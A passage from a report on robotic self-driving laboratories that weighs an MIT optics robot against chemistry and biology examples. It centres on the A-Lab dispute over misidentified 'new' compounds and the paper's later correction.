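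These factors measure the reduction in the number of experiments, not the benefit that the MIT group predicts. A self-driving laboratory saves time by choosing better experiments, whereas the MIT robot builds an experiment that someone has already chosen. A laboratory that did both could multiply the gains. With 1.3 times fewer experiments and the hypothetical 1.56-fold gain from faster setup, a project would run about twice as fast. With the median of 6, it would run more than 9 times as fast, but only for scientists who would otherwise have chosen experiments at random.

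Work at Carnegie Mellon University is closer to the MIT claim because it concerns setup time. According to Goodlede's *AI system helps lab devices 'talk' with each other*, a short summary of a Nature news story, researchers there tested software that connects different laboratory instruments and lets AI agents control them. One team completed in hours an experiment that had previously taken months to set up. This is only one team's experience, and connecting instruments is a different problem from aligning mirrors, but it suggests that "days or months" of setup can sometimes be greatly reduced.

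Remote operation is also well under way in chemistry. Huerta and colleagues describe a Carnegie Mellon facility with more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet. Users state a goal in ordinary language, software turns it into instrument commands and checks them for hazards in a simulation, and mobile robots carry samples between stations. The facility strongly supports the idea of a cloud laboratory, but it is much larger than MIT's single table and robotic arm. Huerta and colleagues do not report how many outside users it serves or how many experiments it completes.

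Robots have worked through the night in several fields. Science in Parliament (2025) describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for clean-energy catalysts on its own for days or weeks. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* reports that a prototype robot at the laboratory's X-ray facility ran an experiment overnight.

People often remain on call, as the title of a Scientific American feature suggests. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) covers laboratories that operate around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. This arrangement still saves a lot of work, but it helps only with faults that someone can fix remotely, which do not include a lens that has fallen on the floor.

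In biology, software has also had to learn from misleading results. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google prototype in which AI agents design molecules, run a liquid-handling robot, read the results and revise the next round. A continuously updated digital model tracks the robot's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, the software checks for collisions, mismatched containers and the risk of drawing up air.

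In a test with the protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognize its target. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better. Scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over a robotic laboratory concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported its first results. According to Chemistry World (2024), the paper originally claimed that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day.

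The targets came from databases of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. For each one, the system worked as follows:

1. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model chose the temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and ground up the product.
3. An instrument measured how the product scattered X-rays, and software used the pattern to identify the compounds in it.
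4. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program used the reactions observed so far to propose a better recipe.

The criticism was about the third step. X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at certain angles. Software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated peaks match the measured ones, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A good match is evidence for that crystal, but a different crystal, or a mixture of several, may match just as well.

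Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections soon after publication and then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full analysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined 43 reported products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new.

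Leeman and colleagues' main objection was about disorder. In table salt, potassium can replace some of the sodium at random without changing the basic crystal structure, and chemists would regard the result as a familiar mixture. A crystal in which sodium and potassium occupied separate, regularly repeating positions could count as a new compound, but only if someone showed that the order was real. The A-Lab's predictions were all for ordered crystals. The group found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the elements were mixed at random. They also thought that some of the X-ray patterns fit known compounds better than the targets.

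They praised the robotics and the choice of recipes. Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the approach was interesting and deserved publication in a leading journal, but that a knowledgeable person still had to analyze the results. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

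The formal correction came more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues wrote that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes among 57 targets, or 63 percent.

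The critics were right about novelty, and the correction drops that claim. It is less clear whether they were right about identification. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful even if the product is partly disordered, so the same powder can be a success by their definition and a known compound by their critics'. But they also say that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, which contradicts some of the critics' findings. The corrected figure is more credible than the original because independent reviewers assessed the new analysis.

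Even after the correction, the A-Lab's output of 353 recipes tested in 17 days was impressive for a robotic system. Only 30 percent of those recipes produced their target. Thirty of the 36 successes came from recipes based on the literature, and just six came from the program that learned from failures. The researchers found that slow reactions had hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the laboratory failed to make. They made two more targets by regrinding some products by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

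### Which lessons apply to optics

The identification problem is much smaller for the MIT laser. A powder can resemble the intended compound and be something else, but the threshold and beam patterns leave little doubt that the robot built a laser. The group also doesn't claim that it is a new kind of laser.

The problem would return once the robot used its experiments to study unfamiliar materials. For example, a transparent film 10 micrometers thick with a refractive index of 1.5 produces ripples about 12 nanometers apart in a spectrum near 600 nanometers, because light reflects back and forth inside it. If a new material was expected to absorb light at a certain wavelength, software might misidentify one of these ripples as the absorption. Measuring a film of a different thickness would expose the error, because the ripple spacing would change. As in the myoglobin test, the robot would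 need to run such a control before acting on the result.

The A-Lab also shows why a success rate needs a clear unit, since it succeeded with 63 percent of its targets but 30 percent of its recipes. Similarly, in the MIT lens trials, the robot always recovered the laser, but only about 38 percent of its placements worked. The A-Lab's complete experiments are better documented than the MIT group's, because Szymanski and colleagues report every target and recipe, including the failures, while the MIT group has not published how many laser builds it attempted.

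The large gains in chemistry may be hard to match in optics. Chemists can test 30 catalysts in parallel or heat several powders at once, whereas an optics robot with one arm usually has to build one experiment at a time. A chemistry robot can also repeat nearly the same procedure hundreds of times with different ingredients, but a new optics experiment may need a different order of assembly and new alignment goals.

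Optics also has some advantages. An optics robot can make more attempts because a misplaced mirror can usually be reused, whereas a failed synthesis uses up its ingredients. The University of Toronto's automation lab says that robots struggle to see transparent, fragile or flexible laboratory equipment. The MIT group largely avoids this problem by putting its glass parts in rigid housings with printed markers.

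Outside scrutiny improved the A-Lab's published record, but the MIT system has received little. As of early December 2026, no optics expert outside the group appears to have publicly assessed the system, and no other laboratory appears to have reported using it. IAIFI's summary comes from the project's own institute, and NEWSru.co.il quotes no outside researchers. The planned cloud application could make independent tests much easier by letting other groups submit their own experiments without building a robot.
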